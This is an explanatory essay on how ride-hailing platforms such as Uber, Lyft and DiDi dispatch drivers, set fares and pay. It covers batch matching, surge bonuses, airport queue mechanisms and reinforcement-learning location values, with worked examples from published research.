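# What gig-platform dispatch algorithms reveal about objective design in multi-party settings

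## How platforms match, price and pay

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms are companies whose apps connect people who want a trip, a meal or a parcel with drivers who use their own vehicles and are paid per job. Uber and Lyft, both American, and the Chinese company DiDi are among the largest. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, counts more than 28 billion trips on the three platforms in 2024, including delivery orders. Every few seconds, the platforms' software chooses which driver or courier to offer each job, which the industry calls dispatch. Other software sets the customer's price and the worker's pay.

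Each of these programs has an objective, a quantity it is designed to raise or lower, such as the number of completed trips or the total time drivers spend on the way to pickups. The company chooses that quantity, and the choice affects several groups at once, all of whom can change their behavior in response. Drivers can refuse jobs, riders can cancel, and both can open a rival app. Platforms have faced this problem for more than a decade, and builders of AI agents face a similar one when an agent acts among people who want different things and adapt to it.

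The rider, or passenger, wants a low price, a short wait and a car that turns up. The driver wants good hourly earnings after fuel and wear on the car, and some say over when to work and which jobs to take. Couriers, who deliver food or goods, want much the same, but their jobs also involve a restaurant or shop. The platform's income is the share it keeps of each payment, so it needs completed trips and needs both riders and drivers to come back. The city gets a new form of transport and some tax revenue, but it also bears the congestion, crashes and pollution, including from the empty miles between riders. None of the published dispatch formulas described below has a term for the city, which acts instead through taxes, licences and pay rules.

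These interests conflict most clearly over idle drivers. Uber (2018), in slides for a conference at MIT, divided a driver's hour into idle time, time en route to a pickup and time on a trip. Utilisation is the share of online time that a driver spends carrying riders. A driver who is online for an hour, waits for 15 minutes, drives to pickups for 12 and carries riders for 33 has a utilisation of 55%; sources that also count the drive to the pickup would report 75%. The 15 minutes of waiting, or standby time, are usually unpaid, but they benefit riders because a free car nearby means a short wait. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, point out that Uber in the UK pays only from the start of the drive to the pickup, so the company can expand its pool of waiting drivers and its service at no cost to itself.

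### One trip from request to payment

A trip begins when the rider enters a pickup point and a destination, looks at a price and an estimated arrival time, and confirms. What happens next is clearest at Lyft, whose engineers have published a good deal about it with academic co-authors. Lyft runs dispatch in cycles of a few seconds, separately for each region. According to Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, each cycle starts from two lists: the riders who still have no driver, and the drivers who are idle and have no offer pending. Filters remove pairs that are too far apart or that involve the wrong type of car. (Real systems can also line up a driver who is about to finish a trip.)

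The software then scores every remaining pair of rider and driver. At Lyft the score depends on predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and the driver's utilisation, among other things. *GenMatch* (2026), a study of dispatch in five of DiDi's international markets, uses 113 features of the order, 140 of the driver and 32 of the pair. The software uses the scores to find the best set of pairs across the whole batch, then sends out the offers.

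An offer appears on the driver's phone and lapses after a fixed time, such as ten or twenty seconds. While it is open, the driver cannot receive another. If the driver refuses, the rider goes back into the pool for a later cycle and waits longer, and the offer has tied up the driver without producing a trip. The acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that a driver accepts, varies widely. When Ekbatani and colleagues calibrated a simulation to Lyft's data, they gave a tenth of drivers a base acceptance rate of 10% and split the rest equally among rates of 30%, 60% and 90%.

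Low acceptance rates have pushed platforms towards offering one job to several drivers at once. The platform can give the job to the first driver who accepts, or wait for all the answers and choose the acceptor with the highest score. Suppose two drivers each accept half the time, and their scores for a job are 1 and 0.6. Offering the job only to the better driver gives an expected score of 0.5. Offering it to both raises this to 0.6 if the first acceptor wins and 0.65 if the best acceptor wins, though waiting for the best acceptor makes the rider wait longer. In the Lyft simulation, offering jobs to as many as three drivers, with the first acceptor winning, cut the average time to a match from about 43 seconds to 39. There is some reason to doubt the simulation's assumption that drivers would keep accepting as before. Uber introduced a first-to-accept feature, Trip Radar, in 24 US cities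 alongside more detailed offers. Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, said in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that a job stayed on screen for a second or two, which was too short to read the details.

After accepting a trip, the driver picks up the rider, drives to the destination, and becomes available again there, whether it is a busy district or an empty suburb. The platform automatically charges the rider's card and credits the driver.

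### From the nearest driver to the batch

Early platforms sent each request straight to the closest free driver, without any of this scoring. As late as 2016, Castillo and Weyl wrote in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* that many services had committed themselves to such a rule. Despite its obvious appeal, the rule fails in two ways.

The simpler failure comes from matching requests one at a time. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give an example from Lyft. A rider requests a car when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two, so the platform sends B. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B but ten from A, and A is the only driver left. Total pickup time is 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. If the platform had waited for the second request before assigning a driver, it could have sent A to the first rider and B to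 the second, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

The other failure starts when few drivers are free, so the nearest one may be far away. Drivers then spend longer travelling to pickups, which leaves even fewer of them free and makes the next pickups longer still. Castillo and Weyl call this a wild goose chase and show that it happens when prices are too low for the level of demand and the platform dispatches drivers immediately.

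Batch matching deals directly with the one-at-a-time problem. The platform collects requests for a few seconds and then assigns them together. *Dynamic Batching of Online Arrivals to Leverage Economies of Scale* (2023) cites descriptions of the practice from Lyft in 2016, for shared rides, and from DiDi in 2017; Uber has since adopted it too. Azagirre and colleagues write Lyft's version as a short optimisation problem. Let a(i,j) equal 1 if rider i gets driver j and 0 otherwise, and let w(i,j) be the score of that pair. Then:

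maximise the sum of w(i,j) × a(i,j) over all pairs,
subject to at most one driver for each rider and at most one rider for each driver.

The top line is the objective, and the bottom line holds the constraints, which are limits the system must respect. A legal minimum rate of pay, or pay floor, can also be a constraint. Nearly all the judgement goes into setting the scores w. A company that wants short pickups gives high scores to close pairs, and one that cares where its drivers end up can raise the scores of trips to places short of cars. Since 2021 Lyft has adjusted the scores by reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of earlier matches.

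A score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. Distance is the classic example, but Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* notes that the closest car is not always the quickest to arrive, because of traffic and street layouts. The Lyft simulation had no real scores for pairs that never met in the historical data, so it used 1 / (1 + straight-line distance), a cruder proxy than Lyft's own. The "match quality" that improved in its results is therefore closeness on a map. *GenMatch* tracks four measures (driver acceptance rate, trip completion rate, pickup time and the value of completed trips) on the grounds that no single one captures the quality of dispatch.

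Longer batches allow better pairings, but riders wait longer to learn which driver is coming. In simulations for *Timing the Match* (2025), fixed batches of 30 and 60 seconds gave slightly shorter pickups but longer total waits than a flexible policy that took about 15 seconds on average to find a match. Even when a policy reduces the total wait across riders, some of them may wait longer. In Lyft's example, the earlier rider waits three minutes instead of the two under the old rule. Amy Ward, who designs matching algorithms, describes a starker case in Chicago Booth's *Hiring Is a Headache*, in which a rider waits four minutes instead of two so that a nearby driver stays free for the crowd about to leave a concert. The rider has no way of knowing that their wait was extended to benefit others.

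### From a fixed commission to two separate prices

Platforms began by paying drivers a fixed percentage of the fare. The National Employment Law Project, an American workers' advocacy group, reports in NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates* (2025) that Uber at first kept as little as 10% in promotions. In the UK it kept 20% and later 25%. The fare itself followed a published formula, which Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, set out: a fixed charge, plus a rate per minute, plus a rate per mile, all multiplied by a surge multiplier. (Two of those three authors worked at Uber, and their Hall is not the author of the 2026 review.)

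Surge pricing temporarily raises fares in places where requests exceed available drivers. It is meant to deter some riders and attract more drivers, who see the high-priced areas on a heat map in the app. When the platform took a fixed percentage commission and surge multiplied the fare, the driver's pay rose in proportion to what the rider paid. Uber (2021) published a sample receipt for a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco with a fare of $19.10, of which Uber kept 25% and the driver received $14.33. At a multiplier of 2, the rider would have paid $38.20 and the driver would have earned $28.65.

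Uber loosened the link between riders' fares and drivers' pay in stages. It had quoted full fares in advance on its shared service, uberPOOL, since 2014, and in April 2016 it began to do so for ordinary uberX trips. Uber's *Upfront fares* presented the change as sparing riders arithmetic, since they would see a sum of money instead of a multiplier. Uber still paid drivers by the actual mile and minute. A spokesman told Fortune (2016) that fare and pay might therefore "differ slightly from time to time", because forecasts of a trip are never perfect. *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers* (Morris, 2017) reported that by May 2017 forecasting error no longer fully explained the difference. In 14 markets, Uber was setting fares partly by what past data suggested customers would pay on a given route, while still paying drivers by the mile and minute. Uber denied that it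 profiled riders by wealth.

Around 2019 Uber began to replace the driver's surge multiplier with a flat sum. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019), whose theory informed the new design, shows the two heat maps that drivers saw, one marked "1.6x" and the other "$7.8". On a trip with standard pay of $10, the multiplier adds $6; on a $40 trip it adds $24. The flat bonus adds $7.80 to either, with some adjustment for very long trips, so a driver in a surge area has less reason to hold out for a long trip.

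The last step was to drop the posted rates for drivers as well. Under full upfront pricing, the platform quotes the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately before each trip, and neither determines the other. Uber started this in some US cities in 2021, had extended it to 24 by March 2022 and planned a wider expansion for 2025. It introduced the system in London in early 2023 under the name "dynamic pricing". Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists inputs including the trip's length and duration, surge, how busy the destination is and how soon the driver is likely to find another job there, but doesn't give their weights. A spokesman told The Markup that long trips would pay less than before and short trips would pay more.

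The take rate is the share of the rider's payment that the platform keeps. It was fixed under the old scheme, but now it depends on what is left after the driver is paid. If the rider on that San Francisco trip pays $24 and the driver still gets $14.33, Uber keeps 40%; if the rider pays $16, it keeps 10%; at $13 it loses money. Uber puts its US average at around 20%, after removing insurance, tips, tolls and certain taxes and fees, and confirms that the figure is negative on some trips. These exclusions can change the figure a great deal. On one of Vance's trips the customer paid $22, Vance received $6, Uber took $9, and the rest went on airport fees and sales tax. Uber's share was 41% of the customer's payment, or 60% of what was left after the fees and tax. Uber said that Vance's trips were not necessarily representative, and two receipts from one driver are not enough to show that they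 were.

Each change in pay also changed what people could see. Under posted rates, drivers could calculate afterwards whether their pay was correct, but most did not learn the destination until they had accepted the trip. Under upfront pricing, drivers see the pay, the destination, and the time and distance of both the pickup and the trip before they decide, but they can no longer work out how the platform calculated the pay. Riders see a total price, which drivers can see in some places but not others. Vance's receipts showed it after the trip. Drivers in the UK are not shown it, and Binns and colleagues report that Uber forbids them to ask the passenger. Since December 2024, the app has shown UK drivers a weekly average take rate.

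Platforms also restrict information to influence workers' behaviour. For a while, Uber let drivers in California see trip details on every offer. Uber reported that pickup times rose by 56%, and in May 2021 it limited the details to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. California was also reopening after the pandemic during those months, so showing trip details may not explain the whole rise.

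### Two drivers, two riders

In a small example that combines matching and pay, driver A is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 5 minutes from rider 2, while driver B is 6 minutes from rider 1 and 8 minutes from rider 2. Rider 1's fare is £10 and rider 2's is £30, and drivers keep 75% of each fare. So far today, A has earned £40 and B has earned £90. There are only two ways to give each driver one rider.

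| | A takes rider 1, B takes rider 2 | A takes rider 2, B takes rider 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pickup time | 2 + 8 = 10 minutes | 5 + 6 = 11 minutes |
| Longest wait | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| A's earnings for the day | £47.50 | £62.50 |
| B's earnings for the day | £112.50 | £97.50 |
| Gap between the drivers | £65 | £35 |
| Platform keeps | £10 | £10 |

An engineer who tells the system to minimise total pickup time gets the left-hand column. One who tells it to minimise the longest wait or the income gap between drivers gets the right-hand column. The platform's revenue is the same either way. The left-hand column saves one minute of driving, but driver A earns £15 less that day and rider 2 waits three minutes longer. In the right-hand column, driver B earns £15 less and rider 1 waits six minutes instead of two. Any objective that favours one column over the other puts some people's interests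 ahead of others', even if its designer never considered them. The old nearest-driver rule did this too. A is the closest car to both riders, so the rule would have sent A to whichever rider asked first.

Constraints and imperfect proxies can reverse the result. Under a rule that nobody may wait more than seven minutes, the system that minimises pickup time has to switch to the right-hand column. Now suppose there is no such rule, but rider 2 gives up after seven minutes. Total pickup time is a proxy for good service and completed trips, but by minimising it the platform loses the £30 fare and is left with £2.50 instead of £10. The table also assumes that both drivers accept. In the right-hand column, B is offered £7.50 for a job that starts with a six-minute drive, and is free to refuse it and wait for something better.

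## What theory predicts when drivers respond to the rules

Driver B can refuse the £7.50 job. If many drivers refuse the same kind of job, the riders who want it wait longer or go without, and a dispatch plan that looked best beforehand performs badly. Economists and operations researchers study this problem with models in which drivers know the platform's rules and do whatever earns them most. They call a rule incentive compatible if a driver can't earn more by refusing some offers than by accepting them all.

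### When free cars run short

A wild goose chase, a spiral of ever longer pickups, can start even if nobody refuses a job. Castillo and Weyl, with Dan Knoepfle of Uber, model it in a uniform district where the platform sends the nearest free driver as soon as a request arrives. They assume that conditions stay steady long enough for the market to settle, and that drivers respond only to average hourly earnings, with more of them working when earnings are higher.

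At any moment each driver is idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a rider. Let L be the number of drivers working, I the number who are idle and Q the number of trips per minute. An average trip lasts t minutes and an average pickup takes T minutes. If Q trips start every minute and each lasts t minutes, then t × Q drivers are carrying riders at any moment. By the same reasoning, T × Q are on their way to a pickup. So:

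L = I + tQ + TQ, which rearranges to Q = (L − I) / (t + T).

Pickups take less time when more drivers are idle, because the nearest free car is closer. When fewer drivers are idle, more are busy, which increases the number of trips, but each job takes longer, which reduces it.

Take an invented city with 100 drivers and 15-minute trips, where the pickup time in minutes is 30 divided by the square root of the number of idle drivers. (A square root is what straight-line driving across a flat area would produce.)

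| Idle drivers | Pickup time | Drivers going to pickups | Drivers carrying riders | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 min | 16 | 48 | 192 |
| 16 | 7.5 min | 28 | 56 | 224 |
| 9 | 10 min | 36 | 55 | 218 |
| 4 | 15 min | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 min | 66 | 33 | 132 |

The city gets 192 trips an hour with either 36 or 4 idle drivers, but riders wait 5 minutes with 36 and 15 minutes with 4. As the number of idle drivers falls from 36 to about 15, trips increase but riders wait longer. Below that, trips decrease and waits continue to lengthen.

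Keeping one more driver idle leaves one fewer to send to riders, but it also shortens every pickup slightly, which frees some drivers' time. If it frees more than one driver's worth, the platform would complete more trips by leaving more cars idle. This is the wild goose chase regime, and it occurs when I / (TQ) is less than ε, where I is the number of idle drivers, TQ is the number on the way to a pickup, and ε is the percentage fall in pickup time when the number of idle drivers rises by 1%. In the invented city ε is one half, so a wild goose chase occurs when there is less than one idle driver for every two on the way to a pickup. Castillo and Weyl estimate that ε lies between a quarter and a half in Manhattan.

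A low fare can start a chase. Suppose riders would request 240 trips an hour at that fare even with a 10-minute wait, but the fleet can complete at most about 224. The pool of idle drivers shrinks and waits lengthen until enough riders give up. If 192 riders an hour will accept a 15-minute wait, the market settles with 4 idle drivers. Drivers then earn little per hour, so some log off and capacity falls again. With 90 drivers, 4 of them idle, the fleet would complete 172 trips an hour.

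Now suppose that at a higher fare, 192 riders an hour are willing to pay for a car five minutes away. The market settles with 36 idle drivers and completes as many trips as before, but each rider waits ten minutes less and each trip pays more. Castillo and Weyl prove more generally that raising the price during a wild goose chase increases both trips and the number of drivers at work, and that a high enough price always ends it. Riders as a group may gain or lose, depending on how much they value the shorter wait. Some of the riders are also different people, because the higher fare excludes those who could wait longer but cannot afford to pay more.

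Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017 fit the theory fairly well. When Castillo and Weyl compared half-hours with similar numbers of drivers, completed trips fell at the longest pickup times, most clearly when few drivers were working. The ratio of idle drivers to drivers heading for a pickup was below one half in 11.4% of the half-hours, and below one quarter in 1.4%. Unfinished trips also became more common as the ratio approached one half, mainly because riders cancelled, but almost any theory would predict more cancellations when few drivers are idle. Uber was already using surge pricing, so the data cannot show how often the chases would have happened without it.

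The same draft uses a version of the model fitted to Manhattan to compare pricing too low with pricing too high. A price 30% below the best one reduced total welfare (the value of trips to riders minus the cost of drivers' time) by 41%, while a price 30% above it reduced welfare by less than 4%. A platform that had to charge one price all week would therefore choose a high one, at the 92nd percentile of the prices it would set hour by hour. On this account, surge pricing mainly lowers prices in quiet hours, which helps riders and may hurt drivers.

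A cap on pickup distance would also prevent the chase. The platform would refuse to send a driver more than, say, eight minutes away, and riders outside that range would have to wait or look elsewhere. Like surge pricing, a cap reduces the number of riders served at once, but it turns riders away based on their distance from a free car rather than their willingness to pay. Its one clear advantage is that it rules out the pickups that tie up drivers for longest. Castillo and Weyl object that it would strand some riders who badly need a trip, and that riders kept in a queue would open a rival app. Uber's product managers also wanted to keep showing each rider an assigned car immediately. Uber had a cap of about twenty minutes but did not tighten it when demand rose.

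The draft describes this comparison as informal. The published version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), concludes that some changes to matching can avoid the problem but that surge pricing performs better. Work on matching remedies continues, and *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) proposes a nearest-driver rule with two matching radii. The case for surge pricing also depends on how welfare is measured. The 2017 draft values a trip at what the rider would pay and bases the shape of the demand curve on the US income distribution, so a rich rider's mild preference can outweigh a poor rider's urgent need. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber data to estimate the actual gains and losses.

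### Short trips, long trips and the end of a surge

The drivers in that model take every job they get. Garg and Nazerzadeh let a driver refuse, and look for a pay formula under which refusing never helps. In their model, the market switches at random between normal and surge periods. Offers reach the driver at random intervals, and each one shows the length of the job, including the drive to the pickup. Refusing carries no penalty, and the driver wants the highest average hourly earnings over the long run. A trip's pay depends on whether the market is in surge when the trip starts, so a driver who sets off at surge rates keeps them even if the surge ends on the way.

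Without surges, paying the same amount for every minute of a trip is incentive compatible. A short trip pays less than a long one, but it frees the driver sooner for another trip at the same rate. Surges upset this balance because they are temporary.

Suppose standard pay is $0.50 a minute, the surge multiplier is 2, and the surge will last another 10 minutes. A driver is offered a 10-minute trip but knows a 40-minute trip will come up in 5 minutes. Over the next 45 minutes, the driver can either take the short trip and then work at standard pay for 35 minutes, or wait 5 minutes and take the long trip. The example assumes no other waiting between trips. Instead of the multiplier, the platform could pay a flat bonus of $12.50 on any trip that starts during the surge.

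| | Take the 10-minute trip | Wait for the 40-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | $10 + $17.50 = $27.50 | $40 |
| Flat bonus of $12.50 | $17.50 + $17.50 = $35 | $20 + $12.50 = $32.50 |

Refusing the short trip gains the driver $12.50 under the multiplier but loses them $2.50 under the flat bonus. The two schemes cost the platform the same for one trip of each length, since the multiplier adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one. If the surge lasted all day, the driver would earn more by taking the short trip even under the multiplier, because they would go on earning $1 a minute and finish with $45, against $40 for waiting.

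Garg and Nazerzadeh express the general case as an average. Let R₁ and R₂ be what the driver earns per hour in normal and surge periods, and μ₁ and μ₂ the shares of working time that belong to each, counting a trip by the period in which it starts. Then:

average hourly earnings = μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂.

The driver's choices affect the shares as well as the rates. Refusing short trips in a surge can increase the surge share, μ₂, because a driver who takes a long trip just before the surge ends keeps earning surge pay after it ends. One driver quoted in the paper had learned this from experience and disliked short trips most in "a waning surge zone". During normal periods, a driver may instead refuse long trips to be free when the next surge begins.

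They then derive a formula that removes these incentives. Pay for a trip of length τ is

w(τ) = mτ + z × q(τ),

where m and z are amounts set separately for normal and surge periods, and q(τ) is the probability that the market will be in the other state when the trip ends. Suppose that surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them an hour. A 10-minute trip that starts in a surge then has a 45% chance of ending outside it, and a 40-minute trip a 77% chance. The second part of the pay is therefore only 1.7 times as large for a trip four times as long. A multiplier would make the surge supplement four times as large, and a flat bonus would leave it unchanged, so the flat bonus is closer. It is still an approximation that pays somewhat too much for the shortest trips and too little for the longest.

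Some version of the formula can always make drivers willing to take every surge trip. But if normal periods pay too little compared with surges, no formula can make them willing to take every long trip in a normal period, because the chance of catching a surge is worth more to them than the trip.

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the argument on records of 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers from RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas that paid by multiplier. They matched each driver who accepted a trip with another who was free nearby, and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. Under the multiplier, higher surges made long trips more valuable, but not short ones. When they recalculated pay with flat bonuses, keeping the total spent at each surge level the same, short trips at high surge levels became worth about $15 an hour more. This simulation supports the claim about what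 short trips are worth, but it cannot show how many more of them drivers would accept, because it assumes that drivers would have behaved as they did under the multiplier.

The best scheme also depends on the market. Flat bonuses work better when surges are short and rare, as they were in Austin, and a multiplier can do better when high demand lasts all day.

### The airport queue

At airports, refusing can pay without any surge at all. If the platform sends each job to the nearest car, drivers crowd around the terminal. Many platforms therefore keep a virtual queue and offer each job to the driver who has waited longest, which most people regard as fair. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*, show how badly this can go when some trips pay much more than others. (FIFO stands for first in, first out.)

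The model has one airport, where riders and drivers arrive at steady rates. The platform cannot change the pay for a trip. Drivers see the destination and pay of each offer, know their place in the queue, and keep that place however many offers they refuse. Each minute of waiting costs a driver c, the amount they could have earned elsewhere. Riders cancel after a certain number of refusals.

A driver who has been offered a trip worth w₂ will hold out for one worth w₁ if the extra wait costs less than the difference in pay. The longest extra wait worth accepting is

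(w₁ − w₂) / c.

In the paper's main example, each minute brings one $75 trip (perhaps to a distant suburb), six $25 trips to the city centre and three $15 trips to nearby hotels. Waiting costs drivers $20 an hour, or a third of a dollar a minute, so a driver offered $25 would wait up to 150 minutes for the extra $50 from a $75 trip. Since one such trip comes up every minute, the first 150 drivers in the queue will all refuse to go to the city centre. Each refusal takes about ten seconds, and riders cancel after twelve refusals, or about two minutes, so the request never reaches the drivers further back who would have accepted it.

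Five drivers arrive at the airport each minute, enough to supply five trips, but only one trip a minute takes place. Drivers keep joining the queue until it reaches 225 drivers and a wait of nearly four hours, when the cost of waiting equals the whole $75 and joining is no longer worthwhile. Riders to the city centre get no cars, the platform loses four trips out of five, and the drivers end up no better off than if they had driven away empty, even though each made a sensible choice.

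The obvious fixes have drawbacks. If the platform forces drivers to accept every trip, someone who has waited two hours may get a $9 trip. If it hides the destination, experienced drivers phone the rider to ask. Offering trips to the newest arrival first would remove the reason to decline a trip and wait for a better one, but drivers could go offline and on again to become the newest, and most people would think the rule unfair.

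Castro and colleagues start from a rule that skips the drivers who would refuse. The platform offers $75 trips to the front of the queue and $25 trips to drivers from position 150 back. Four out of five arriving drivers accept a $25 trip at once. The fifth waits 150 minutes for a $75 trip and, after $50 in waiting costs, also nets $25. All five trips go ahead. But drivers who have moved ahead of position 150 can no longer get a $25 trip to the city centre, even if they want one and newer arrivals are being offered them.

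Under their preferred rule, the platform divides parts of the queue into groups and offers each trip to a random driver in the front group. If that driver refuses, the trip goes to a random driver in the next group back, and so on. A cheap trip therefore needs only one or two refusals, instead of 150, to reach a driver who may want it.

Random assignment also removes the profit from refusing trips, as a second example in the paper shows. Eight drivers arrive each minute, and riders cancel after only two refusals. The platform offers every trip to the driver at the front, who refuses anything below $75. It then offers each refused trip to a random driver between positions 180 and 360. Nine of these cheaper trips come up every minute for the 180 drivers in that group, so each driver gets an offer about every 20 minutes. A driver who refuses a $15 trip waits an average of 20 minutes, at a cost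 of $6.67, for an offer worth $21.67 on average. That leaves $15, the same as the refused trip. At the front of an ordinary queue, the next offer comes within seconds, so refusing costs almost nothing.

In this example, the airport supplies eight trips a minute, compared with one under the ordinary queue. Drivers wait 45 minutes on average and earn $15 each after waiting costs. Choosing drivers at random from the whole queue would produce the same averages, but their net earnings would vary more, with a standard deviation of about $22 instead of $9. Castro and colleagues prove that, in their model, no rule that shows drivers the trip and lets them refuse it without penalty can complete more trips or give drivers a higher total payoff. Sending drivers who refuse to the back of the queue would not improve on it either, because that penalty becomes lighter as the queue gets shorter.

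They tested the rules in simulations of O'Hare airport in Chicago, with trip values estimated from city records. When very few drivers arrived, the ordinary queue did as well as the other rules, because every driver could get a well-paid trip. With ten drivers and twelve riders arriving each minute, the ordinary queue matched the other rules only if riders would wait through more than 100 refusals, or over fifteen minutes. When more drivers arrived than riders, every rule left drivers with nothing after waiting costs, so better dispatch could not solve the problem of too many drivers. Drivers in these simulations followed the model's equilibrium, so the results show what would happen if real drivers made the same calculations.

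### Prices for each route and moment

Flat bonuses and randomised queues both work around prices that make some trips better than others. In *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018) correct the prices themselves, using a mechanism that sets a separate price for every combination of origin, destination and time. A trip to a quiet suburb pays more because the driver will struggle to find work there. Trips from a stadium become more expensive before the match ends, so drivers have no reason to switch off the app and wait for the crowd.

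The platform works out the plan that maximizes riders' total value minus drivers' costs, then finds prices that support it, and recalculates whenever a driver departs from the plan. Accepting every dispatch is the best choice for each driver as long as the others accept theirs. Ma and colleagues also prove that no mechanism with the same economic properties could make acceptance the best choice whatever the other drivers do.

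Many sets of prices would support the plan, and the mechanism uses the set that pays drivers least, a choice that is essential to the proof. A driver who accepts every trip under incentive-compatible rules may therefore still be poorly paid, because the rules guarantee only that refusing trips would not pay more.

Castro and colleagues regard such prices as an ideal that platforms cannot reach at airports. Tripling the fare for a short trip would drive riders away, and the posted rates per minute and mile prevented platforms from reducing pay on long trips. Upfront pricing drops the posted rates, which gives platforms more room to reduce that pay.

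### What the models leave out

All of these results depend on drivers knowing a great deal. Drivers in the airport queue model know how many riders and drivers arrive each minute, and those in the surge model know how long surges tend to last. The mechanism of Ma and colleagues requires complete information about supply and demand over the whole planning period. Real drivers have to guess, and new drivers guess less accurately. This does less harm under an incentive-compatible rule, because a driver who accepts every trip loses nothing. Under the other rules, experienced drivers can pick the good trips and leave the rest to drivers who have not yet learned to refuse them. Some models relax part of the information requirement. For example, *Dynamic Pricing Provides Robust Equilibria in Stochastic Ride-Sharing Networks* (Cashore, Frazier and Tardos, 2022) combines strategic drivers with random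 demand and random driver supply.

Drivers in the models also believe what the platform tells them. A driver in an ordinary queue can watch their position number fall, but one in a randomised queue has to trust that the draw is fair and cannot distinguish bad luck from a system that favours someone else. In the example with eight arrivals a minute, drivers who move ahead of position 180 get no offers for three hours, until they reach the front and are offered a $75 trip. Staying is the better choice on the model's numbers, and the equilibrium depends on it, but a driver who suspects a fault or a trick may well leave.

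These models also leave out fatigue. An hour of waiting costs the airport driver $20 whether it is the first of the day or the eleventh, and Garg and Nazerzadeh's driver maximises average earnings over an infinite time horizon. Neither driver has to be home by a certain time or dislikes driving in the dark. Under any of these pay formulas, a driver near the end of a shift may refuse a well-paid 40-minute trip in the wrong direction, and a platform would be wrong to treat that refusal as a sign of bad pricing.

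Rival platforms may be the most important factor that these models omit or simplify. Ma and colleagues leave them out for simplicity, and the other models include them at most as a fixed alternative wage or as part of the riders' response to price. Many drivers keep two apps open (multi-homing), which lowers the cost of waiting because a job may arrive from the other app. If this halves the cost of waiting at the airport to $10 an hour, a driver offered a $25 trip will wait up to 300 minutes for a better one instead of 150. The groups in a randomised queue would then be in the wrong places, and the platform would have to estimate a waiting cost that depends on its competitor's prices. Drivers in these models also decide alone, which excludes agreements to log off or refuse trips together.

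## Experiments run by the platforms

A platform can also try a dispatch rule on real drivers and riders and measure how they respond. The best-documented tests concern reinforcement learning, which DiDi and Lyft brought into dispatch because batch matching considers only the current riders and drivers and ignores where each trip leaves the driver. A driver who takes a good fare to an empty suburb may then wait an hour for the next one.

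### Putting a value on a driver's location

Lyft's software keeps a running estimate of V(s), the money that an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before logging off, and the other stops early with $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is the average, $225. The score of a possible match is then

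Δ = r + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation, V(s) is the value of the driver's current location and V(s′) that of the rider's destination. The trip lasts for time d, and γ is a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less. These scores become the w(i,j) of the batch-matching problem, and an assignment solver picks the set of matches with the highest total.

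Suppose driver A is in a place worth $100. One rider will pay $12 to go downtown, which is worth $105, and another will pay $15 to go to a suburb worth $90. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the downtown trip scores $12 + $105 − $100 = $17 and the suburb trip scores $15 + $90 − $100 = $5. Driver A gets the downtown trip, which has the lower fare, and the suburb rider has to wait for another car.

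Suppose there is also a driver B, in a place worth $90, who scores $27 with the first rider and $15 with the second. Both ways of pairing the two drivers with the two riders then total $32. The learned values therefore matter most when one side outnumbers the other, because they determine who goes unmatched. When everyone can be matched, the choice of pairing depends on discounting and on the risk of cancellation, which tends to rise with the distance to the pickup.

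After each round of matching, the software moves V(s), its estimate of a location's value, a small step towards the fare plus the discounted value of the destination. If a driver sits idle, the estimate for that location falls slightly. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels several days later.

The future earnings in this formula are an average driver's, not those of the driver who gets the offer. A driver who needs to be home in an hour has the same V(s) as one who will work all evening. The solver also maximises the total score across the fleet, so it may give one driver a poor trip if that raises the total. The formula has no separate term for the rider's wait, which counts mainly through cancellations. Azagirre and colleagues describe r as the driver's earnings in one passage and as the trip fare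 in another. The two rise and fall together under a fixed commission, but under upfront pricing a trip with a high fare can pay the driver little, so an algorithm that maximises fares may not maximise drivers' income.

DiDi's version makes the trade-offs easier to adjust. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, score each pair as

c × [w₁ × fare + w₂ × (γV(s′) − V(s)) − w₃ × penalty],

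where c is the chance that the trip goes ahead and the penalty can be, for example, the pickup distance. The software first rescales the fare, the change in value and the penalty to run from 0 to 1, so that the weights are comparable. The engineers then used a simulator to find the weights that did best on a chosen goal, such as total driver income.

The best weights varied widely between cities. In one city, the weight on pickup distance stayed below 0.01 all day. In another, where riders cancelled more often, it rose from 0.22 in the morning to 0.55 at night. In both, the weight on the immediate fare fell during the day, because the system starts with all location values at zero and has learned little by the morning. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar system that uses a learned value function as one signal in matching.

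### Why a platform cannot simply split its users

Technology companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. In dispatch the two halves share drivers, so a change that helps one half can hurt the other, a problem statisticians call interference.

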